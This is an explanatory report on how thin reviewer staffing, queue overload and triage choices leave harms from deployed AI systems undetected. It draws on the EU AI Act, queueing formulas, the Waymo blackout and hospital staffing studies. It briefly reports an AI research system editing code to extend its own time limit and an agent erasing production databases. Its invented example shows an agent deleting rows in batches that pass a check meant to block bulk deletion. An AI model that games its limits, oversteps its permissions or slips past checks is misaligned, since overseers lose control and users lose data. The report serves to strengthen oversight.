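# How reduced oversight capacity affects undetected harms from deployed AI systems

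## Who watches an AI system in use, and what can go unnoticed

A deployed AI system is one in real use by the public, an organisation, or the company that built it. These systems make mistakes and people misuse them, so the companies that build and run them try to find harm and stop it. They use software that screens outputs, staff who read conversations or check an agent's work, and engineers on call. Public authorities also watch from outside. All of this except the software depends on people having the time and knowledge to look. A company that cuts its review team, or leaves nobody on duty on Sundays, may find fewer harms and find them later. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records the harms they miss.

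Researchers define "oversight" in different ways. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar, defines it as people monitoring AI-supported tasks, usually while they run, and intervening to reduce risk. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which mostly detects and repairs them afterwards. By their definitions, a filter that blocks an answer is control, while a person reading yesterday's transcripts is doing oversight. In practice the two work together, because people have to find the failures that the filter misses.

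### The layers, in two invented cases

At eleven on a Saturday night, a man tells the chatbot on a medical clinic's website that his chest has felt tight since dinner. The chatbot's reply attributes the tightness to a strained muscle and recommends rest. Before the reply appears, an automated filter scores it for signs of trouble. The filter's designers built it to catch abuse and dangerous instructions. Calm, wrong medical advice resembles neither, so the reply goes through.

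The man's wife calls an ambulance anyway, and from the hospital that night he presses the thumbs-down button under the reply. This creates a flag, which is a signal from a filter, a user or a colleague that a case may need human review. The flag waits for a reviewer, who examines a system's outputs, actions or users for signs of harm. A reviewer who sees the danger can pass the case to an on-call responder, who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to act at once, for instance by switching off the chatbot's advice on chest pain. The clinic may also notice the problem if a nurse reads transcripts or the man complains. The regulator is usually the last to notice, and depends on reports, complaints and its own inspections.

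The man is not an overseer. Langer and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act does not require private end-users to oversee AI systems, and they count patients who use mental-health chatbots as users, not oversight staff. But the man's complaint still matters, because Motahhare Eslami, one of the seminar's speakers, described studies in which ordinary users found harms that formal audits had missed.

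Real chatbots have failed in much the same way. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EDPS, the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, which advised patients of a British public health service around the clock. In 2018 the Care Quality Commission, the healthcare regulator, reported that the checker had sometimes missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. Two years later a BBC investigation found that it still could not consistently identify critical symptoms.

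The second case involves an AI agent, a system that plans how to reach a goal and carries out the plan using tools such as files and databases. On a Friday afternoon, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to delete dormant accounts from the customer database. The agent treats anyone without an order in the past year as dormant, so it deletes the accounts of some customers who are still waiting for refunds. An automated check would have blocked a command to delete the whole table, but the agent deletes rows in small batches and the check permits each one. The developer reads the agent's summary, sees that the tests passed, and goes home. At two in the morning, monitoring software alerts the on-call engineer to a fall in the number of accounts. She knows a colleague had planned a clean-up, so she closes the alert. On Wednesday, customers start to complain. The data-protection authority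 learns of the deletions only if the company or a customer reports them.

The developer's shortcut is common. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at a single large technology company. Some treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct, and the developers generally aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The sample is small and consists of heavy users at well-resourced firms, and the interviewers expect less experienced people to have more trouble. The paper also cites a real production incident like the one in this example, in which an agent from the company Replit erased databases.

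The engineer was awake and could have stopped the agent, but she did not know what it was doing. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that effective oversight of agents consists of knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention, and that intervention is of little use without the other three. They add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. They also describe a case in which someone who saw only the finished result would have missed the problem. During tests of the AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana AI, an experiment exceeded its time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

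### Four ways to miss a harm

A harm may never be noticed. If the man with chest pain had not pressed the button, and the reviewers read only flagged sessions, nobody would have looked at his session. To catch a session like that, the clinic would need a better filter or would have to give reviewers some sessions picked at random. Hiring more reviewers would not help if they still read only flagged sessions. It does help directly when there are more flagged sessions than the current staff have time to read.

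Late detection is the failure that depends most plainly on staffing. Detection delay is the time from when a harm starts until someone who can act recognizes it. If the first reviewer to see the chest-pain session starts work at nine on Monday, the delay is 34 hours. A reviewer on duty at nine on Sunday would cut it to 10. During those extra 24 hours, the chatbot may give the same advice to other people. Delay also grows when flags arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, even if someone is always on duty.

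A person can also look at a harm and not recognise it, as the engineer did when she closed the alert. Manheim and Homewood point out that human review is far from perfect at finding mistakes, partly because reviewers may lack the understanding needed to catch a given type of failure. Ten more reviewers with the same gap would mostly make the same error. Extra staff can help a little if they allow more time per case or a second reading, but training, experience and language matter more here.

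Finally, someone may recognise the harm, but no one corrects it. A nurse at the clinic sees that the advice was dangerous, but only the chatbot's supplier can change it, and the supplier's support line is closed until Monday. A responder on duty at the weekend would solve that, but adding staff does not help where the overseer lacks authority. EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. The algorithm gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

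An undetected harm is one that no responsible overseer has recognised by the date of counting. This includes harms that nobody saw and harms that a reviewer saw but misjudged. It excludes harms that someone recognised and then ignored, although the victim is no better off. Any figure for undetected harm needs a date, because the chest-pain session, for example, would count as undetected on Sunday and as detected on Tuesday.

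### What oversight capacity consists of

Oversight capacity is the people, hours, expertise and tools available to find and stop harms in a given period. If two nurses at the clinic each spend three hours every weekday reading chatbot transcripts, the clinic has 30 hours of review a week and none at the weekend.

Coverage is the share of cases, or of hours, that receives any review. If the chatbot holds 1,000 sessions a week and the nurses read 250, coverage is 25% of sessions. If both nurses read during the same three hours, five days a week, they cover only 15 of the week's 168 hours, or about 9%.

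Sensitivity is the share of examined harmful cases that the reviewer recognises as harmful. If 10 of the 250 sessions contain harmful advice and the nurses spot 8 of them, their sensitivity is 80%.

Multiplying the two gives the share of all harmful cases that the nurses catch:

share caught = (coverage of harmful cases) × (sensitivity)

If 40 of the week's 1,000 sessions are harmful and the nurses pick sessions at random, about 10 of the 40 will be among the 250 they read. They catch 8 and miss 32, because they misjudge 2 and never read the other 30. A filter can improve on this without extra staff. If its flags bring 30 of the 40 harmful sessions into the 250, the nurses still read 25% of all sessions but now read 75% of the harmful ones, and at the same sensitivity they catch 24. In practice, the clinic knows how many harmful sessions it caught but not how many there were. The number caught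 rises when the nurses read more, even if the chatbot is doing no more harm than before.

Skill mix is the proportions of staff with different training, experience, languages and authority. If the clinic replaces one nurse with a receptionist who has had two days of training, it still has 30 hours and can still read 250 sessions. But its capacity has fallen, and sensitivity will drop, probably most for unusual symptoms.

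Case mix is the make-up of the cases in a period or team, by severity, type and difficulty of recognition. For example, most patients might ask about repeat prescriptions one week, when wrong answers are easy to spot, and more might describe vague pains the next, when wrong answers are harder to spot. If the nurses' sensitivity drops from 80% to 70% between the two weeks, they may still be working as well as before, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the harder cases.

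### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on both the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or biometric identification (listed in Annex III). Others are part of products covered by existing safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I).

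Article 14 concerns design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

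Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a ratio of reviewers to cases or the hours they must be on duty. Article 26(3), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Article 14 requires a specific number of people in only one situation. When a system identifies somebody remotely by biometrics, for instance from camera footage, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This rule applies to each decision and doesn't set how many reviewers a deployer needs in total, beyond those two.

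The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a July 2026 law amending the AI Act, also gives no staffing figure for the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body. Its preamble calls only for a "sufficient number" of permanent expert staff. The law rewrote the Act's duty on staff knowledge, so providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

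Two further articles apply after release. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance and risks, which the law firm Cobalt describes as a continuing obligation that needs continuous resources. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). When the Commission published draft guidance in 2025, it listed early detection of risks among the aims of this reporting duty. But according to a guide for deployers at agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the duty begins when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider can therefore take six months to notice a harm without missing the reporting deadline, and if it never notices, it never has to report.

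Most of this is not yet binding. The July 2026 regulation postponed the sections that contain Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Published accounts conflict on when Articles 72 and 73 apply. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the date both start to apply. This is the Act's general application date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left it in place. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead gives December 2027 and August 2028 for incident reporting.

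The amending text partly supports each reading. It postpones only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are outside that chapter, so formally the general date applies to them. However, the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The text also exempts most systems already on the market when those sections take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The duties in Articles 72 and 73 may therefore apply to few systems before December 2027, in which case the Latvian dates are the ones that matter in practice.

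### Direct evidence

An obvious way to study reduced oversight would be to vary the number of reviewers on a company's AI review team, or the hours they cover, and count the harms they miss. Reviews of the field give little reason to expect many such studies. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe significant empirical gaps in research on human oversight of AI. They say most of it is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies that use mostly artificial checking tasks and proxy measures of success. Research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. Their own study uses interviews, which can show how developers check an agent's work but not what share of its errors they catch.

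Controlled studies provide some evidence. In one that EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. The study is evidence about sensitivity, but it doesn't show how many scans would go unread in an understaffed department, or how long an urgent one would wait on a Sunday. Langer and colleagues list time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight, and propose measuring how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs. Recording those measurements alongside staffing levels and the time of day would begin to provide the missing evidence.

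Until companies publish data of that kind, estimates of how staffing affects undetected AI harm have to rely on the longer records of hospitals, banking supervision, workplace and product inspection, cybersecurity and online moderation. People in those fields also search many cases for a few dangerous ones, with limited hours and uneven skill. The resemblance is only partial, because a doctor will usually notice eventually if a patient deteriorates unseen on a ward, whereas there may never be a record linking a chatbot to a man who stayed at home on its advice.

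## How too few reviewers produce missed and late detections

In most review teams, a person opens a case only after a filter or a user has flagged it, and the review helps only if it comes soon enough to limit the damage. So the share of harms caught in time is a product of three shares:

share caught in time = (share flagged) × (share of those reviewed in time) × (share of those recognised)

Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 harmful events, and filters and users flag 600 of them. If reviewers open 70% of the flagged events in time (420) and recognise 80% of those as harmful, they detect 336. If the company then halves review coverage, reviewers open only 35% of the flagged events in time (210) and, at the same recognition rate, detect 168. The company records half as many harmful events as before, even though the system still causes 1,000.

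The reasons for missed events also change. Before the cut, the team missed 664 events: 400 were never flagged, reviewers didn't reach 180 in time, and they misjudged 84. After the cut, the team missed 832: 400 were never flagged, reviewers didn't reach 390 in time, and they misjudged 42. A manager who tracks only reviewers' mistakes would see them fall by half and might conclude that the smaller team was doing better work.

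The same thing happens when use of the AI system grows but the review staff doesn't. Naito (2026) expresses this as a formula in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that review AI-written submissions. If V is the number of outputs in a period, p the probability that an output contains an error and d the probability that a reviewer detects an error, the institution observes Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). Suppose use of the system doubles, so there are 2,000 harmful events, and the same team now reaches 35% of flags in time. It still detects and records 336 harms, but the number it misses rises from 664 to 1,664.

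If reviewers open half as many flags but can tell which are worst and open those first, they miss fewer than half of the harms they would otherwise have caught. They may miss more than half if they also spend less time on each case, since people tend to recognise less when they hurry.

### How long a flag waits

Whether a reviewer reaches a flag in time depends on the queue in front of it. Five quantities describe the queue:

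- λ is the arrival rate, the average number of flags per hour.
- μ is the number of reviews one reviewer can finish in an hour. If a review takes six minutes on average, μ is 10.
- c is the number of reviewers on duty.
- a = λ/μ is the workload, measured in reviewers. If a is 2.4, the flags contain enough work to keep 2.4 people busy.
- ρ = a/c is utilisation, the share of reviewers' working time that arriving cases take up.

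If ρ is 1 or more, the backlog grows as long as flags keep coming. Flags also wait when ρ is below 1, because they arrive irregularly. Four may come in one minute and none in the next fifteen, and reviewers can't use idle time to review flags that haven't arrived yet.

The standard formula for several people serving one queue is Erlang C, after A. K. Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. It gives the probability P that a new flag finds every reviewer busy:

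P = T / (S + T)

where

T = (aᶜ / c!) × 1 / (1 − ρ)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

Here c! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to c. The mean wait W, in hours, is then

W = P / (cμ − λ)

The bottom of that fraction is the team's spare capacity, the number of extra reviews it could finish in an hour.

With three reviewers and 24 flags an hour, a is 2.4 and ρ is 0.8. S is 1 + 2.4 + 2.88 = 6.28, and T is 2.304 / 0.2 = 11.52, so P is 11.52 / 17.80, or about 65%. Spare capacity is 30 − 24 = 6 reviews an hour. The mean wait is 0.65 / 6 hours, or about 6.5 minutes.

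The formula also gives the share of flags that wait longer than a limit t, which is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t). If the team counts a review as "in time" when it starts within 15 minutes, then 1 minus this share at t = 15 minutes is the share of flags reviewed in time, the middle step of the detection chain. The last column below applies this to 1,000 harmful events, with 60% flagged and 80% recognised as before.

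| Reviewers | Flags per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Flags waiting over 15 minutes | Harms caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | 80% | 2.6 minutes | 3% | 468 |
| 3 | 24 | 80% | 6.5 minutes | 14% | 411 |
| 3 | 28 | 93% | 26 minutes | 53% | 225 |

The first two teams have the same amount of work per person, but flags wait two and a half times as long in the smaller one. When one reviewer is stuck on a long case, a team of six still has five people who can take the next flag, while a team of three has only two. So splitting a large team into small ones, by product or by language, lengthens waits even if nobody leaves.

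The third team receives only 17% more flags than the second, but its mean wait is four times as long because its spare capacity is two reviews an hour instead of six. A team at 93% utilisation can look efficient in a budget and still be close to failing. Here, one more flag an hour would raise the mean wait to about 56 minutes.

In the simplest kind of cut, unlike in these cases, a company dismisses three of its six reviewers while 48 flags an hour keep coming. The remaining three can finish 30 reviews an hour, so the backlog grows by 18 an hour. At the end of an eight-hour shift, 144 flags are waiting, and the newest will wait nearly five hours. The Erlang C queueing formula doesn't apply to this team because the backlog keeps growing.

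The formula assumes that flags arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary widely around an average of six minutes, that reviewers are equally fast and take flags in order, and that nobody abandons a case. Some of these assumptions make the formula overestimate the waits. If every review took exactly six minutes, for example, the waits would be roughly half as long.

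The formula assumes that flags arrive at random, which is the assumption most likely to make it too optimistic for AI systems. One faulty update can cause the same bad answer in hundreds of conversations, so the flags come in bursts. Suppose 60 extra flags arrive at once. The team of six can do 12 spare reviews an hour, so it clears them in about five hours. The team of three needs about ten hours if it normally receives 24 flags an hour, and about thirty if it receives 28. New flags wait behind the old ones until the backlog clears. Public offices have seen similar surges. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting.

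### What teams do when they can't keep up

A team whose backlog keeps growing will leave some cases unread, whether or not anyone chooses which ones. Teams commonly deal with this in four ways, and each leaves different harms undetected.

A team can sort flags by severity and review the most severe first. Suppose three reviewers receive 10 urgent and 24 routine flags an hour. They can read all the urgent flags almost immediately and still have time for 20 routine ones, leaving four unread each hour. If the labels are right, this is the least harmful way to work with too few reviewers. But someone has to assign the labels before anyone has read the case properly. The chatbot reply that attributed a man's chest pain to a strained muscle was calm and polite, and a quick sort might well have labelled it routine. Triage also hides harms that are individually small. An agent that overcharges each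 customer by two euros may never produce an urgent flag.

Reviewers can also read a random sample of flags, but this makes rare harms easy to miss. If they read one flag in four, there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that they will see none of the flags from a fault that has produced only three, while they will almost certainly see at least one from a fault that has produced fifty. Sampling also wastes some attention on harmless cases and leaves some severe ones unread. But the team knows what fraction it read and can estimate what it missed, which it can't do if it picked the cases by hunch.

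Teams can also raise the filter's threshold, the score above which it flags a case. The halved team described earlier reached 35% of flags in time and detected 168 of 1,000 harms. If it raises the threshold until only 35% as many flags arrive, and these contain half of the harms the filter used to flag, the team can read every flag in time. Of those flags, 300 are harmful, and the team detects 240 of them, 72 more than before. But the number of harmful events that produce no flag rises from 400 to 700. These are the events the filter scores least accurately, such as unusual failures or conversations in a language it handles badly. The filter excludes the same kinds of case every day, so waiting longer doesn't help. The team's own figures still show an empty queue and complete review.

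Overloaded reviewers can also close cases unread, such as every flag older than a week. This can hide any kind of harm, but mostly the kinds that were already waiting longest. If the software marks these cases as "resolved", anyone who later counts harms will count them as harmless, and the records will not show the overload. A separate label for unread cases would prevent this and take almost no effort to add.

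Reviewers can avoid all four by reading faster, but Naito treats this as another form of the same shortage. When the work exceeds the time available, reviewers either leave some outputs unread or read each one less thoroughly.

### The San Francisco blackout

Review teams rarely publish their queues, so overloads are hard to observe from outside. One was visible in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars there.

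Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant, a person who checks the scene and confirms that it may go, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days later. The company said that a concentrated spike in these requests had created a backlog, and that delayed answers had added to the congestion.

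According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities commission, some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others retrieved the rest by hand. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo says traffic and other drivers caused some.

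The delays affected people outside the cars. According to an account of a city hearing the following March by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this looks like the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. City staff had trouble getting help by telephone too, and one response took almost an hour. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about a car in front of a fire engine. The mayor apparently did not learn until after 8 p.m. that the service had stopped two hours earlier.

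Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of 17 February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. At the time of the blackout, the fleet had just over 2,500 vehicles, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo has not published the number of assistants on duty that evening.

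Calculating how busy remote assistants are requires the number of requests as well as the ratio of cars to people. If each of 3,000 cars requested help once an hour and each answer took one minute, the requests would occupy 50 people, so 70 assistants would be busy 71% of the time. At two requests per car an hour, the work would require 100 people, 30 more than are available. These rates are hypothetical because the real ones are secret. When a US senator asked seven companies, including Waymo, in 2026 how often their remote staff step in, all seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

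Accounts of the cause differ a little. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, which Waymo's filing doesn't mention. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called it an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that poor handling of the queue could have pushed delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Some stopped cars were blocking others, so answering requests in the wrong order could give a car permission to move while another car still blocked it.

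Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert. At the hearing, Waymo also described a new triage system. According to the SFCTA, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its operational capacity. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for such failures, Cyprus Mail reports.

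The blackout is good evidence that a burst of requests can overwhelm a remote team within an hour, but it is not a case of undetected harm. The cars that got late answers were stopped in plain sight, and the company logged the stops. A chatbot, by contrast, keeps answering users when its reviewers fall behind, and the public can't see that flags are waiting for review.

### Limiting the load on each reviewer

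Several proposals from 2026 would make AI systems wait when their reviewers have no spare capacity. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest that an organisation set a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. The organisation would track how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they catch errors planted as a test. When the load exceeds the maximum, it would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also propose letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that can be undone, so that people review only the rest.

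With a cap of eight reviews an hour per person, the team of three would accept 24 flags an hour. If agents sent 28 requests for approval an hour, four of them would have to wait outside the queue, along with the work that depended on them. The reviewers would stay near 80% utilisation, and the agents' owners would lose time because of the shortage. Part of the cap's appeal is that the owners would notice, since a shortage of reviewers is harder to ignore when it delays work than when it lets harm through.

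The cap slows the agents down, and speed is usually why a company bought them. It also commits the company to paying reviewers for time when no case is waiting, about a fifth of their hours in this example, which will look like waste to anyone seeking savings. A company could instead require fewer approvals. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, argues for leaving routine work to the agent within set limits, because too many requests cancel the benefit of delegating and can make the reviews worse. But whenever a company drops an approval, it relies on someone having correctly judged that kind of action to be safe.

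Some companies already limit working time. May Mobility, another driverless-car company, gives its remote assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Such breaks protect attention but take up about 12% of each person's time. If the team of three took them without extra cover, its utilisation at 24 flags an hour would rise from 80% to about 91%. Limiting working time therefore lengthens the queue unless the company adds staff or reduces the number of cases.

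Naito proposes a cap on submissions for institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices, courts and journals. The institution would estimate the reviewing effort each submission needs from things it can count, such as pages and citations, and limit the total effort it admits. Submissions beyond the cap would wait. Naito argues that hiring alone can't solve the problem if the load keeps compounding. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the review staff once delays overload by only 2.6 years. In simulations, the cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Those figures rest on assumed growth rates, not measured ones, and the advantage disappeared in most simulations if the cap's effect faded within about six years. Naito also lists drawbacks for the people who submit. They may wait too long for a decision they are entitled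 to, the estimate of effort may be wrong, and those with money can pay to get past obstacles that stop others.

Slowing a system down works best when a person must approve an action before it happens, because the action waits until someone reviews it. It helps less when a flag concerns something that has already happened. Pausing the clinic's chatbot on Saturday night would protect the next patient, but the man with chest pain would already have his wrong answer. Waiting can also be dangerous, as the firefighters found. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state, since a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help may not be safe.

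## What happens to detection when staff numbers change

The calculations so far assume that a team with less time reads fewer cases and that nothing else changes. But staff can protect their most important work, and the people they watch can react when staff leave. Researchers have studied hospitals, savings banks and Wikipedia when the number of people watching changed or the software that helps them stopped working. Most of these studies counted deaths or bank failures, which happen some time after someone notices or misses a problem.

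### Late and missed checks on hospital wards

Nurses regularly record each patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, so that they notice when someone gets worse. One of the hospital studies, *The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs* (Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), measured these checks directly. It matched 2.9 million sets of vital signs, recorded over three years from April 2012, with the staff rosters of 32 wards in a large hospital in the south of England.

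The hospital set the time of each patient's next check by an early warning score, which rises as vital signs become more abnormal. The healthiest patients were due a check every 12 hours, and sicker ones more often. Redfern and colleagues counted a check as missed if it was overdue by more than 67% of the planned interval. An hourly check therefore counted as missed more than 100 minutes after the last one, and a 12-hourly check after about 20 hours.

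By this measure, nurses missed 17% of all checks and 44% of those on the sickest patients. Some of that gap may come from the definition, since a check done 45 minutes late counts as missed if it was due hourly but not if it was due every 12 hours.

Staffing made little difference to how many checks were missed. The wards averaged 4.75 hours of registered-nurse time per patient per day, and each extra hour was associated with 1.7% fewer missed checks. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, was 1.3% to 2.1%. An extra hour is about a fifth more registered-nurse time, yet for the sickest patients it would lower the share of checks missed only from 44% to about 43%. The effect would have been far larger if the number of checks had been proportional to nursing time, as the number of reviews is in the earlier examples.

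Redfern and colleagues think most missed checks had causes other than staff numbers. Nurses probably used their own judgement about who needed checking, some patients were away from the ward for scans or operations, and nurses are reluctant to wake people at night. Nurses on a busy ward may also keep up checks by neglecting other work, which this measure would not capture. And if the hospital assigned more nurses when patients needed more care, the figures would understate the effect of extra staff. The study covers one hospital and can establish only an association.

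### Deaths on understaffed shifts

Other studies tracked patient deaths. In *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (2011), Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues matched nearly 198,000 admissions to one large US teaching hospital with the staffing of every eight-hour shift. The hospital's system estimated how many nursing hours each ward needed on each shift. The researchers called a shift understaffed if total nursing hours fell at least eight short of that estimate, the equivalent of one missing nurse. About 16% of shifts were understaffed.

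Each understaffed shift during a patient's stay raised the hazard of death by 2% (95% confidence interval 1% to 3%). The hazard is the rate at which patients still in hospital die at a given point in their stay. When the researchers counted only shifts from the previous two days, the increase was 5% per shift. The effect on any one patient is small. In a hospital where 1.9% of patients died, three understaffed shifts would raise that risk to about 2.0%. But about a third of patients had three or more such shifts on their wards during their stay.

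Each shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges raised the hazard by 4%. These shifts did not necessarily have fewer nurses, but the nurses on duty had more work. This fits the queueing model, in which extra arrivals raise utilisation just as absent staff do.

In *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018) studied the same English wards over the same three years as Redfern and colleagues. Across 138,133 admissions, the hazard of death was 3% higher for each of the first five days of a stay on which the ward had less registered-nurse time than its own average. Within the range they observed, the risk rose steadily as nursing hours fell, and they found no threshold below which a shortage was harmless.

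*Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, which compares 19,287 ward-days, gives a less certain picture of small shortages.

| Registered-nurse hours below target | Change in odds of a patient death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | +4% | −7% to +17% |
| 8 or more | +6% | −6% to +20% |
| 12 or more | +9% | −5% to +26% |
| 16 or more | +23% | 0% to +50% |
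| 20 or more | +26% | −2% to +62% |
| 24 or more | +37% | +1% to +85% |

The estimates rise at every step, but the intervals are wide, and those for the first three rows are consistent with no effect. Wards may cope well until they are about two nurses short, but it is just as likely that small shortages have small effects that a study of this size can't separate from chance.

More recent studies mostly agree that low staffing is dangerous. *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) found a higher risk of death after days of low staffing among 626,313 admissions, and temporary staff removed only part of the added risk. *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026) found higher mortality after understaffed day shifts on 82 Japanese wards,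 but not after understaffed evenings and nights.

Reduced staffing could increase deaths by causing missed checks, but on these numbers that is not the main route. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that an extra hour of registered-nurse time per day would lower the hazard of death by 8% for a patient with a stay of typical length. On the same wards, the same extra hour was associated with only 1.7% fewer missed checks. Even if every death followed from a missed check, and deaths fell in proportion to missed checks, that would explain about a fifth of the 8%. Nurses also interpret what they measure, call doctors and give treatment, and a shortage can delay all of these. The death figures therefore combine failures to notice with failures to respond, so they do not measure detection alone.

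### Comparing a ward with itself

Hospitals with more nurses often differ in other ways too. They may have more money, better equipment or healthier patients, any of which could reduce deaths. Such factors are called confounders because they influence both oversight and outcomes, which distorts the apparent relationship between the two.

*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight public hospitals in Catalonia, found that being on a ward with more than 90% of the required nursing hours was associated with a 59% lower risk of death than being on a ward with less. This isn't directly comparable with the 2% for one understaffed shift, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something besides nursing contributes to it. One possible reason is that sicker patients require more nursing hours, so a ward full of them will look poorly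 covered even if it has as many nurses as the ward next door.

The Needleman and Griffiths studies avoided much of this by comparing each ward with itself. In effect, they tested whether patients did worse on a day when two nurses were off sick than on a normal day. The building, equipment, managers and usual kind of patient are the same on both days, so none of these can explain a difference.

Factors that change from day to day can still distort the link between low staffing and deaths. For example, influenza could keep nurses at home in the same week that it kills patients. Griffiths and colleagues checked and found that, among patients who died, influenza was slightly less common in those who had experienced low staffing. Their results also changed little when they adjusted for weekends, when other professions may be short of staff too. Needleman and colleagues could not identify patients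 with do-not-resuscitate orders, who are more likely to die and may also affect how many nurses a ward gets.

Comparing a ward with itself also covers a narrower range of staffing levels. On the English wards, registered-nurse time typically varied by about 18% around each ward's average, so data like these can't predict what happens when a hospital permanently loses half its nurses. The effect may be much steeper at extremes. *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, a systematic review, reports typically small effects, with seven of twelve studies linking more registered nurses to fewer deaths. But it includes an intensive care study in which the risk of death was 3.5 times as high with more than 2.5 patients per nurse as with less than one.

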